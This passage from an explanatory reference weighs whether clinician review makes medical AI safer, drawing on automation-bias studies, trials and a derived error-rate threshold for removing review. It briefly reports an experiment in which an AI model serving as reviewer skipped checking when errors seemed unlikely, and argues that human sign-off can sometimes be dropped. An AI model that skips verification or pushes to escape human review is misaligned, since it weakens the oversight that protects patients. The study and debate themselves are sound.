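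The physicians also rated whether each source supported the AI's answer. They resisted a wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported it, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians already inclined to accept the AI's answer may have judged its sources more favorably, so the sources may not have caused all of the difference. Still, the physicians were examining the evidence, as hospitals hope they will, and often misjudging it.

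*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would catch a faulty tool by watching what happened to their patients. The 105 physicians, who had 13 years of experience on average, each saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had labeled each patient as either highly or weakly sensitive to a new drug, but the labels were meaningless because 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately after deciding whether to treat.

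The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and to 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer for both was 50. Their treatment choices helped to hide the mistake. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, but only about 14 of the 30 others, mainly because fewer of them got the drug. Anyone who compared recoveries without allowing for treatment would think the labels worked.

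In a second experiment the drug had no effect on anyone, and physicians didn't notice that either. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on clinicians to discover a tool's errors during ordinary work, because the AI's advice influences which treatments they give and therefore which outcomes they see.

### Do training and experience protect clinicians?

In some tasks, experience partly protects clinicians from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. According to the review, wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3%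 to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, likewise found that experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow incorrect advice. The physicians studied by Vinas and colleagues seem to be an exception. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) notes that these physicians' results closely matched those of lay people in an earlier study. This is probably because radiologists know what a suspicious mammogram looks like, whereas nobody could know anything about an invented drug. Experience probably protects clinicians mainly when they can work out the answer independently.

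Clinicians who are more willing to reject an AI's diagnosis can still be wrong when they do. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, professors switched to the AI's 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. But when the professors rejected the AI's diagnosis, they ended up with the correct one in only 11 of 26 cases.

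The evidence on training is weaker. Every physician in the Pakistani trial had taken the 20-hour course, which didn't remove the problem, but the trial doesn't show whether the course reduced the problem. Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions after a specific warning about automation bias. Lyell and colleagues reviewed other attempts, such as exposing people to software failures and prompting them to verify the software's output, and concluded that these had achieved little.

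### Do students and simulated cases exaggerate the effect?

The prescribing experiment probably overstates what would happen in a hospital. Only 5.8% of the students had any training in electronic prescribing, and no patient could come to harm. Without software, the students missed half of the dangerous drugs, and an experienced prescriber would presumably miss fewer.

Some studies also overstate reliance by counting every agreement with wrong advice, although doctors can make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* controlled for this by including consultations in which physicians couldn't see the AI's suggestion. They reached the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 19 of those 47 consultations, compared with 29 of 51 (57%) when they could see it. The suggestion therefore accounted for at most about 16 of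 those 57 percentage points, and even that difference could be chance. The prescribing experiment is less open to this objection because it compared students' errors with and without the software.

However, the experiments may understate the problem in one respect, because simulations contain far more errors than a working tool would. The prescribing software was wrong in half the scenarios where it was switched on, which should have made students suspicious. A tool that is wrong once in 1,000 orders gives its users almost no practice at noticing errors. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people became worse at detecting failures as automation became more reliable.

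The evidence from real patients is limited. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. The acceptance rate is far below the 64% of scenarios in which students obeyed a false alert. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the gap is some reason to think the laboratory figures are too high. The study also shows that clinicians still accept wrong output when treating real patients.

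*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real clinics, reports a more reassuring result. The researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments, and found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians with and without its help. But they hadn't planted any errors, so the trial can't show what these physicians would have done with a wrong assessment.

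The models in these experiments are also less capable than the best current ones. A better model would make fewer errors, but there is no obvious reason doctors would catch more of those that remain. The evidence that people catch fewer errors when they have a tool is strong, because it comes from students, specialists and real patients, and from several kinds of software. The size of the effect in practice is much less certain, so the 28.7 points from the prescribing experiment shouldn't be applied directly to a particular hospital.

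### How a clinician can override too much and rely too much

Clinicians in the previous section overrode most of their alerts, sometimes more than 90%, while students in the prescribing experiment followed nearly two-thirds of the false ones. The two groups behaved differently because they had learned different things about their software. Hospital clinicians see irrelevant alerts all day. The students saw only a handful of alerts, each about a seemingly serious danger, and half of the scenarios with support had a correct alert.

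Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect "disuse". In the example of 1,000 orders, an alert is right about 8% of the time, and the absence of an alert is right about 99.9% of the time (891 of 892 orders). A doctor who learns these odds will give alerts little attention and unflagged orders none. That doctor will sometimes override a correct alert (disuse) and sometimes miss a danger that the tool didn't flag (misuse), perhaps for the same patient.

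Studies find both errors in the same groups of people. The students in the prescribing experiment overrode correct alerts in 8.3% of scenarios. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where the AI was wrong, and kept a wrong answer in about a third of the cases where the AI was right. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. The balance between the two errors varies. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted a wrong output from an AI agent 49 times and distrusted a correct one five times.

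*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an error, even though the system was performing about as well as expected. But clinicians who trust a recommendation less may still accept it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) found that 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but accepted half of the incorrect ones.

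A heavy workload could lead the same clinician to make both errors, since dismissing an alert and trusting the absence of one are the quickest responses. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, and Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more per visit. The prescribing experiment found no effect of interruptions, but an interruption lasting one calculation is less demanding than a full clinic.

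Reducing a tool's false alerts should make clinicians take the remaining alerts more seriously, but reducing its missed cases gives them even less reason to check orders it hasn't flagged. An estimate of how many errors clinicians catch therefore applies only to tools about as accurate as the one in the study.

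## Does a clinician's review make an AI's decisions safer?

Clinicians miss many of an AI tool's errors, but a reviewer who catches only a few could still be worth keeping. Testing this requires comparing the AI's decisions before and after a clinician approves or changes them, which few studies do.

Many studies compare AI with clinicians. An AI that outperforms the average doctor may still make some errors that any doctor would spot, so these studies don't show that review is useless. Other studies compare clinicians with and without AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without. That is a good reason to give physicians the tool, but whether they improved the AI's answers depends on how well it would have done alone. They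 improved them if it would have scored 60%, and made them worse if it would have scored 85%.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question for clinical practice is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it. This is true as long as a physician has to make the decision, but the comparison can't show whether that requirement is a good one.

Suppose an AI decides 1,000 requests for repeat prescriptions and gets 20 wrong, and a clinician then reviews them all. If the clinician catches 22% of the errors, the share of unflagged dangers that students noticed in the prescribing experiment, four or five wrong decisions get corrected. But the clinician also reviews 980 correct decisions, and wrongly reversing five of them (0.5%) would cancel the gain. A more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions that the clinician could wrongly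 reverse. This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally severe, which they may not be. Still, a study that counts only the errors caught will make review look useful even if the clinician introduces as many errors as they correct.

### When the AI is better than the person

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine very different tests, they used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in average scores as a multiple of the typical spread of scores:

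g ≈ (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They call an improvement over people alone "augmentation" and an improvement over both people alone and AI alone "synergy". Studies that compare clinicians with and without AI can only show augmentation, because they don't test the AI alone.

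The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One research team found both patterns using the same experimental setup. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

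This is the main evidence that human review can do harm, but it applies only indirectly to medicine. Many participants were students or paid online workers, and the results varied enormously between experiments. Picking the better performer after seeing the scores also slightly overstates its performance, because part of its lead may be luck.

People may also do better when they can learn from their mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the same papers and found tentative evidence that human–AI combinations did better when participants learned whether their answers had been right. A clinician who signs off prescriptions all day presumably seldom hears how the patients did. Feedback doesn't always help, though. The physicians in the previous section who tested an invented drug saw every outcome and still believed the AI's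 meaningless labels.

Reviews limited to healthcare suggest the same, though less firmly. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. Routine sign-off usually follows the second pattern. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that clinicians using language models did not consistently outperform the models alone, but described the evidence as highly uncertain.

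### Two diagnosis trials with the same cases

The best-known medical example is a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty US physicians worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps. The median score was 76% for physicians who could use GPT-4, 74% for those with only their usual resources, and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

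The trial doesn't prove that doctors make AI perform worse when they review its decisions, because the physicians were consulting a chatbot rather than checking a finished decision. They also wrote their own prompts, while the researchers refined the prompt for the AI-only runs, so the physicians may never have seen answers as good as the ones that scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion* adds that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations for the physicians' failure to benefit, such as poor prompting or dismissing correct suggestions.

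*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the six cases and the scoring with 70 physicians. The researchers instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyze each case independently, compare its conclusions with the physician's, and critique both. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first and revised after seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw the analysis first. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from the assisted physicians' scores.

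A better-designed exchange therefore closed most of the gap, although simply taking a second look may have contributed to the 82%. But the physicians did not measurably improve on the AI alone. They also spent more than ten minutes on each case, far longer than a clinician approving a queue of routine decisions could spend on each one.

The AI's second opinion wasn't very independent either. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them first, but only 3% of the time when it hadn't. The AI had instructions to ignore the physician's answers until it had finished its own analysis. A hospital that wants the AI and the clinician to catch each other's mistakes should record the AI's answer before the AI sees the clinician's.

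In other medical tasks, the person clearly improves on the AI. In *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, a randomized trial of reports on nerve and muscle tests, AI reports averaged 0.70 out of 1, while physicians averaged 0.94 whether or not they used AI. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care. AI drafts revised by a physician earned high ratings more often than text written by AI or a physician alone.

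| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosis with an ordinary chatbot | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnosis with a structured exchange | 75% | 87% | 82% to 85% |
| Reporting nerve and muscle tests | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| End-of-life explanations (share rated highly) | 65% | 53% | 85% |

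In these examples, adding a person improved on the AI only where the person alone was already better than the AI. Six results are too few to establish a rule, but they match the pattern in the larger meta-analysis.

### Evidence from real patients

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the right comparison in real care. At a virtual urgent care clinic run with the US hospital group Cedars-Sinai, an AI system from the company K Health interviewed patients by chat and recommended a diagnosis, drugs, tests and referrals. A physician then saw the patient by video and made the decision. Expert physicians scored both the AI's initial recommendations and the physician's final ones for 461 visits.

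Raters judged the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' in 67.1%. They rated 2.8% of the AI's recommendations potentially harmful, compared with 4.6% of the physicians', though the confidence intervals overlap. The AI scored higher in 20.8% of visits and the physician in 11.3%, so if these scores are right, always following the AI would have improved about 96 visits and worsened about 52.

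Several features of the study probably favored the AI. It left out 133 visits in which the AI had withheld its recommendations because of low confidence. The experts knew which recommendations came from the AI, and K Health paid for the study and had employees take part in the scoring. An optimal score also required following guidelines, some of which K Health had built into the software as rules. Physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's advice, and nobody knows how many did, so the study doesn't show how well they would have checked it. When the AI and the physician disagreed, nobody carried out the AI's plan, so patient outcomes can't be compared.

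*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports outcomes from a trial of 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide most of the care. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without GPT-4o built into the record system. The model read what the officer entered and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

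The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Officers with AI wrote better notes, with 74% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and 71% higher odds for the treatment plan.

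No patients in the trial received care from the AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the officers made the AI safer. It does show that inferring patients' health from the quality of written work is risky. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* summarizes the result as an improved process without an improved outcome. That is slightly too strong, because the researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures and could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

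An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and found the AI's advice sound far more often than the officers' decisions about whether to follow it. The panel rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, and the panel judged 71.6% of their decisions unjustified.

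That doesn't mean the AI should have made the decisions. A red alert appeared only when the AI thought the officer had made a serious mistake, so the sample leaves out every case the AI wrongly marked green. The AI also depended on the history and examination findings the officer recorded. If it had acted on every red alert by itself, it would have carried out about 42 unsafe or inappropriate recommendations per 1,000.

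### What a reviewer adds

Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify autonomous diagnosis, because clinicians had selected and summarized the cases. A written case gives the AI the facts a doctor would normally have to gather. With a real patient, someone has to notice that she is short of breath, examine her abdomen, or find out that she would rather live with the symptom than take another drug.

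The urgent care study found some evidence of this contribution. Physicians adapted better than the AI to information that emerged during the consultation. Zeltzer and colleagues had the experts consider details such as a patient's travel plans when judging whether antibiotics were reasonable for a borderline sinus infection.

A reviewer can add information that isn't in the record only by talking to or examining the patient. A doctor who approves prescriptions from the same record the AI used can contribute only knowledge and attention. People call both "clinician review", but evidence that consulting with the patient helps doesn't show that approving prescriptions from the record helps too.

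Even a quick look may catch a gross error. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, a physician noticed that the AI had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, which is below the usual threshold. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 2,100 written cases. When the AI failed in that study, humans often knew the correct diagnosis. Average scores could badly understate the value of catching such errors. If an AI makes a potentially fatal error once in 1,000 cases, a test with six cases will almost certainly miss it, and so can't show how often reviewers would have stopped it.

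### What a reviewer costs

Reviewers also reverse correct decisions. The ear-image study from the previous section, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, allows a rough count. Clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis 104 times and reached the correct one in 33 of those cases. In 33 other cases, they first agreed with the AI's correct diagnosis, then switched to a wrong one. The corrections and new errors are about equal, even before counting the 71 rejections that ended in a wrong diagnosis. The AI was presumably right in many of those, so accepting its diagnosis every time would probably have been more accurate.

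Reviewers can also give good advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomized study of 227 radiologists in which the AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure. Seeing the AI's output didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average, because they didn't rely on it enough.

Review also takes time. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores on patient-management cases by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case. For some treatments, the wait for a clinician matters more than the time the clinician spends on review. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached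 the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care from physicians. The trial did not test AI with clinician review, but a delay of several days to approve each change would erase much of the advantage.

A reviewer can also have good reason to accept AI advice that they think is wrong, because disagreeing can bring them more work and risk than agreeing. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who believes that a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy, but to override it the doctor must write a justification, reassure the patient and risk liability if the tool turns out to be right.

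### Should hospitals delegate some decisions outright?

Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that clinician review shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors and can't serve as a failsafe. Jia and colleagues go further, proposing that the AI decide some cases alone, clinicians decide others without seeing its output, and the two handle the rest together. Since people and AI tend to make different kinds of error, each case should be assigned to whichever arrangement makes its likely errors easiest to avoid.

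Criteria for dividing cases between AI and clinicians could include the type of task, the patient's history, the importance of the decision, the AI's confidence, and the known weaknesses of both the AI and clinicians. For example, about 30% to 40% of large-bowel biopsies are normal. The AI would report some of the normal ones by itself, and a pathologist would look at anything abnormal, even if the AI was confident.

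Letting the AI report confident "normal" results without review would concentrate pathologists' attention on the patients most likely to be ill. But if the AI mistook a cancer for normal tissue, nobody would check the case. The plan therefore depends on the AI rarely being both confident and wrong.

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in JAMA by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, argues that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks, including diagnosis and guideline-based prescribing. Citing the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, they infer that having people correct an AI that outperforms them will probably make its performance worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

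The first step of the argument relies mostly on simulated cases, as the four co-authors acknowledge, and sometimes on comparisons that put physicians at a disadvantage. In one cited study, the physicians had no colleagues, textbooks or internet access. The second step applies an average from mostly non-medical experiments to decisions where a rare error could kill. Medical Economics notes that one co-author runs the healthcare company Curai Health and another has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. But most of the studies predate the newest kinds of model, so they may underestimate how well AI now performs alone.

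In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said physicians "have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Most people probably wouldn't, but that is weak evidence that a physician needs to review a repeat prescription for a stable patient.

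Ranji argues more convincingly that success on separate tasks doesn't establish better care, and that only real-world comparisons of health outcomes, safety and patients' experience can. The research so far falls well short of this. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* examined 140 studies and found that they usually measured short-term task performance rather than results for patients. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that, on complex reasoning, AI alone can beat people who use the same AI, but it too calls for studies in live clinical settings.

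Letting an AI decide without a clinician's review is easiest to justify for narrow decisions where the record contains nearly everything that matters, the AI is clearly more accurate than its reviewers, and the reviewers do little more than sign off. Opponents' objections are strongest when someone has to examine or talk to the patient, or when the worst errors are too rare to show up in a test on a set of cases. They also want real-world evidence, but the same demand applies to sign-off, and none of these studies shows that routine sign-off of an AI's decisions protects patients.

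Hospitals could collect much of the missing evidence before letting an AI act on its own. They could record the AI's decision before a clinician opens the case, then ask experts to judge both the AI's decision and the clinician's, knowing what later happened to the patient but not which decision came from the AI. If the clinician's changes turned out to do no good, it would mean patients are already exposed to all of the AI's errors. That alone wouldn't justify autonomy. If those errors are too frequent or too serious, the hospital should stop using the AI for these decisions, with or without a reviewer.

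## How low must the error rate be before review can be removed?

Removing review makes sense if it lowers the total harm to patients, including the harm that reviewers do themselves. The formula below, which is this reference's own and not a published standard, turns that idea into a maximum error rate. It needs six quantities:

- e, the AI's error rate
- c, the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer catches
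- h, the share of correct decisions that a reviewer spoils
- L, the average harm of an AI error
- M, the average harm of a reviewer's error
- d, the cost of review and delay per case

All the harms have to be in the same unit. In the examples, one unit is the harm of a reviewer's typical mistake, such as refusing a repeat prescription the patient should have had. The harm d includes both the patient's wait and the clinician's time.

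If the AI acts alone, the only harm comes from its own errors:

harm per case without review = eL

A reviewer removes some of that harm but misses a share 1 − c of the errors. The reviewer also spoils some of the correct decisions, and every case takes time:

harm per case with review = e(1 − c)L + (1 − e)hM + d

Removing review lowers harm when the first total is smaller than the second. Subtracting e(1 − c)L from both sides leaves:

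ecL < (1 − e)hM + d

The left side is the harm that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is what the review costs. Solving for e gives the threshold:

e < (hM + d) / (cL + hM)

The three examples below all use h = 0.005, M = 1 and d = 0.001. The reviewer overturns one correct decision in 200, and reviewing 1,000 cases is as bad as wrongly refusing one prescription.

| Case | c | L | Threshold | AI errors allowed per 10,000 cases |
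|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reviewer, minor errors | 0.6 | 1 | about 1% | 99 |
| Poor reviewer, minor errors | 0.1 | 1 | about 5.7% | 571 |
| Good reviewer, severe errors | 0.6 | 100 | about 0.01% | 1 |

In the first case, the AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, and the reviewer catches 60 of them. But the reviewer also wrongly changes about 50 of the 9,900 correct decisions, and the review itself costs the equivalent of another 10 errors, so the total loss almost equals the gain.

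Most of that cost comes from h, the rate at which the reviewer spoils correct decisions. If h were zero, the threshold in the first case would fall from 1% to about 0.17%. Few studies have measured h, and a hospital that guesses it could be wrong about the threshold by a factor of six.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads financial documents. Review is worthwhile only if the chance of an error exceeds the error rate that remains after review plus the ratio of the review cost to the loss from an error. The two rules give the same answer when an AI error and a reviewer's error do equal harm. The paper also concludes that no single confidence threshold is best for every part of a document, because some errors cause larger losses than others.

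### Why does a worse reviewer make autonomy look better?

The AI in the second case can make almost six times as many errors as the AI in the first and still qualify to act alone, only because its reviewer is worse. If the reviewer caught nothing, the threshold would exceed 100%, so any AI would qualify.

The formula correctly shows that a reviewer who catches no errors and sometimes spoils a good decision can only do harm. But it compares only this reviewer with no reviewer. A company that wanted its AI to act autonomously could exploit that by giving reviewers 20 seconds per case and then showing how little they catch.

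The same thing could happen without anyone intending it. Medical Economics mentions evidence that endoscopists lost some of their own skill after exposure to AI-assisted colonoscopy, which would lower c over time. Reviewers may also check less as the AI improves, and not only because they get complacent. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. The model was told that each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error would waste 10 hours, so checking a whole draft (27 minutes) saved time on average only if the chance of an error exceeded 4.5%. When the stated chance was 2%, the model checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of reviews. The experiment doesn't show how people behave, but a sensible person facing the same tradeoff would also stop checking a reliable tool. If c were first measured after that point, it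 would be very low.

The comparison should therefore include a third option, better review. Suppose the AI errs in 3% of cases and each error does one unit of harm. The AI acting alone does 30 units of harm per 1,000 cases. With the poor reviewer, harm plus the cost of review comes to about 33 units, so removing that reviewer improves the result. With a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors, the total is about 22, even if careful review costs five times as much. Careful review would remain the best option until it cost about 13 times as much as poor review.

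Some evidence suggests that better review is possible. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 cases based on doctors' written requests for specialist advice, then gave some of the cases to 101 generalist physicians. Physicians with AI help wrote better plans than those without, but left out many of the AI's appropriate suggestions. If they had added all the suggestions the AI gave them to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the plans or the suggestions alone.

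The reviewer could also be another AI. Wu and colleagues found that having one model check another's advice reduced potential harm, but only if the final reviewer was a strong model. Teams of models from different companies did better than one company's models checking their own work, probably because their errors overlapped less. Patients may accept an AI reviewer, since in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, people with an eye disease cared about the error rate and whether the result was checked, but hardly at all about whether the checker was a person or an AI. If a hospital adds an automated checker, e becomes the error rate of the two systems together, and a human reviewer is worth keeping only if they improve on that.

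Sometimes a hospital can't improve review at a reasonable cost. The formula would then allow the AI in the second case to act alone with 571 errors in 10,000 decisions, which may be too many. So the hospital also needs an absolute limit on harm, above which the AI must not act alone even if reviewers contribute little.

### How doctors decide whether to test a patient

The algebra above is decades old. Doctors face a similar choice when a patient might have a disease and they can treat, do nothing, or order a test first. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, Pauker and Kassirer described the treatment threshold in 1975. It is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good, when no further test is available. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the formula:

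treatment threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H)

B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. If B is 19 times H, the threshold is 1/20, so the doctor should treat anyone with more than a 5% chance of having the disease.

Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds an imperfect test, which splits the single threshold in two. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only between them, where the result could change the decision.

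Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, works out both. The lower threshold is:

(false positive rate × harm of needless treatment + cost of test) / (sensitivity × harm of failing to treat + false positive rate × harm of needless treatment)

This becomes the formula for removing review if we treat an AI error as the disease, the clinician's review as the test, and reversing the decision as the treatment. The reviewer's c is then the test's sensitivity, and h is its false positive rate. Removing review from a very reliable AI is like not testing a patient who is very unlikely to be ill.

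Above the upper threshold, reversing all of the AI's decisions without reading them would do less harm than reviewing them, so the AI shouldn't be making these decisions at all. In the third case, with severe errors and a good reviewer, the AI could act alone at error rates below 0.01% and would need a reviewer between 0.01% and the upper threshold of about 2.4%. With minor errors and the same reviewer, the upper threshold is about 71%.

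This kind of formula gives a precise answer, but its inputs are partly value judgments. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that doctors haven't used the treatment threshold model much, because the calculated thresholds often looked implausibly far from what they do in practice. Forty years on, there is still no agreed method for setting a threshold, according to the review of tuberculous meningitis.

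Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the classic formula counts an outcome twice if the same outcome defines the disease and measures the harm. A hospital could easily make a similar mistake with AI errors. Suppose only one wrong renewal in 20 hurts anyone. The hospital can count every wrong renewal and use the average harm, which is low because most are harmless, or count only the harmful ones and use the much greater harm each of those does. If it counts only the harmful ones but uses the average for all wrong renewals, it will understate the total harm by a factor of 20.

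Djulbegovic and colleagues also let patients weight harms and benefits differently. If a patient minds a treatment's side effects twice as much as the formula assumes, the treatment threshold should double. Patients could also give more weight to an AI's error than to an equally harmful error by a doctor, which would raise L and tighten the threshold for autonomy.

### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) turned the treatment threshold into a way of scoring prediction tools, called net benefit. It rewards a tool for correct positive results and penalizes it for false ones:

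net benefit = correct positives / all cases − (false positives / all cases) × p/(1 − p)

Here p is the threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which a patient would want treatment. It reflects how much worse a missed case is than a needless treatment. As *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains, a threshold of 5% means that leaving the disease untreated would be 19 times worse than treating someone unnecessarily.

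The tool from the first section cancels 9 dangerous orders and 99 safe ones in every 1,000. If missing a dangerous order is 19 times as bad as cancelling a safe one, the tool's net benefit is 0.009 − 0.099/19, or about 0.004. If it is only nine times as bad, the net benefit is −0.002. The net benefit is zero at 11 times, the same break-even point as before.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so a hospital can compare the AI alone with the AI plus a reviewer without first agreeing on exactly how to weigh the two kinds of error. Suppose a reviewer blocks 79 of the 99 wrong cancellations, but also 1 of the 9 correct ones. Ignoring the time and money review takes, adding the reviewer is better unless a missed dangerous order is more than 79 times as bad as a wrong cancellation. Doctors who disagree about whether the figure is 10 or 40 can still agree to keep the reviewer.

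*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* applies similar reasoning to mammograms. The researchers simulated using an AI called Mirai to clear the scans it rated least suspicious, without a radiologist reading them. At one cut-off, radiologists read 85,220 fewer scans and 223 cancers were missed. At a stricter one, they read 41,127 fewer and 49 cancers were missed. (Both counts of missed cancers fall after adjustments.) Moving from the stricter cut-off to the looser one saves about 250 readings for each additional missed cancer. The paper doesn't recommend a cut-off, but a clinic that chose the looser one would be accepting that trade-off, at least implicitly.

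Net benefit counts correct results, which don't always help patients. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* describes a trial in which doctors detected a rise in CA-125, a blood marker for ovarian cancer, earlier than usual and started chemotherapy sooner, but the patients didn't live longer. An AI that acted on such a rise could be right every time without extending patients' lives, so B and L should be based on patients' outcomes wherever possible.

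### Should AI be better than current care, or just good enough?

A relative standard requires the AI to do no worse than the care it would replace, while an absolute standard sets a maximum error rate regardless of how good current care is.

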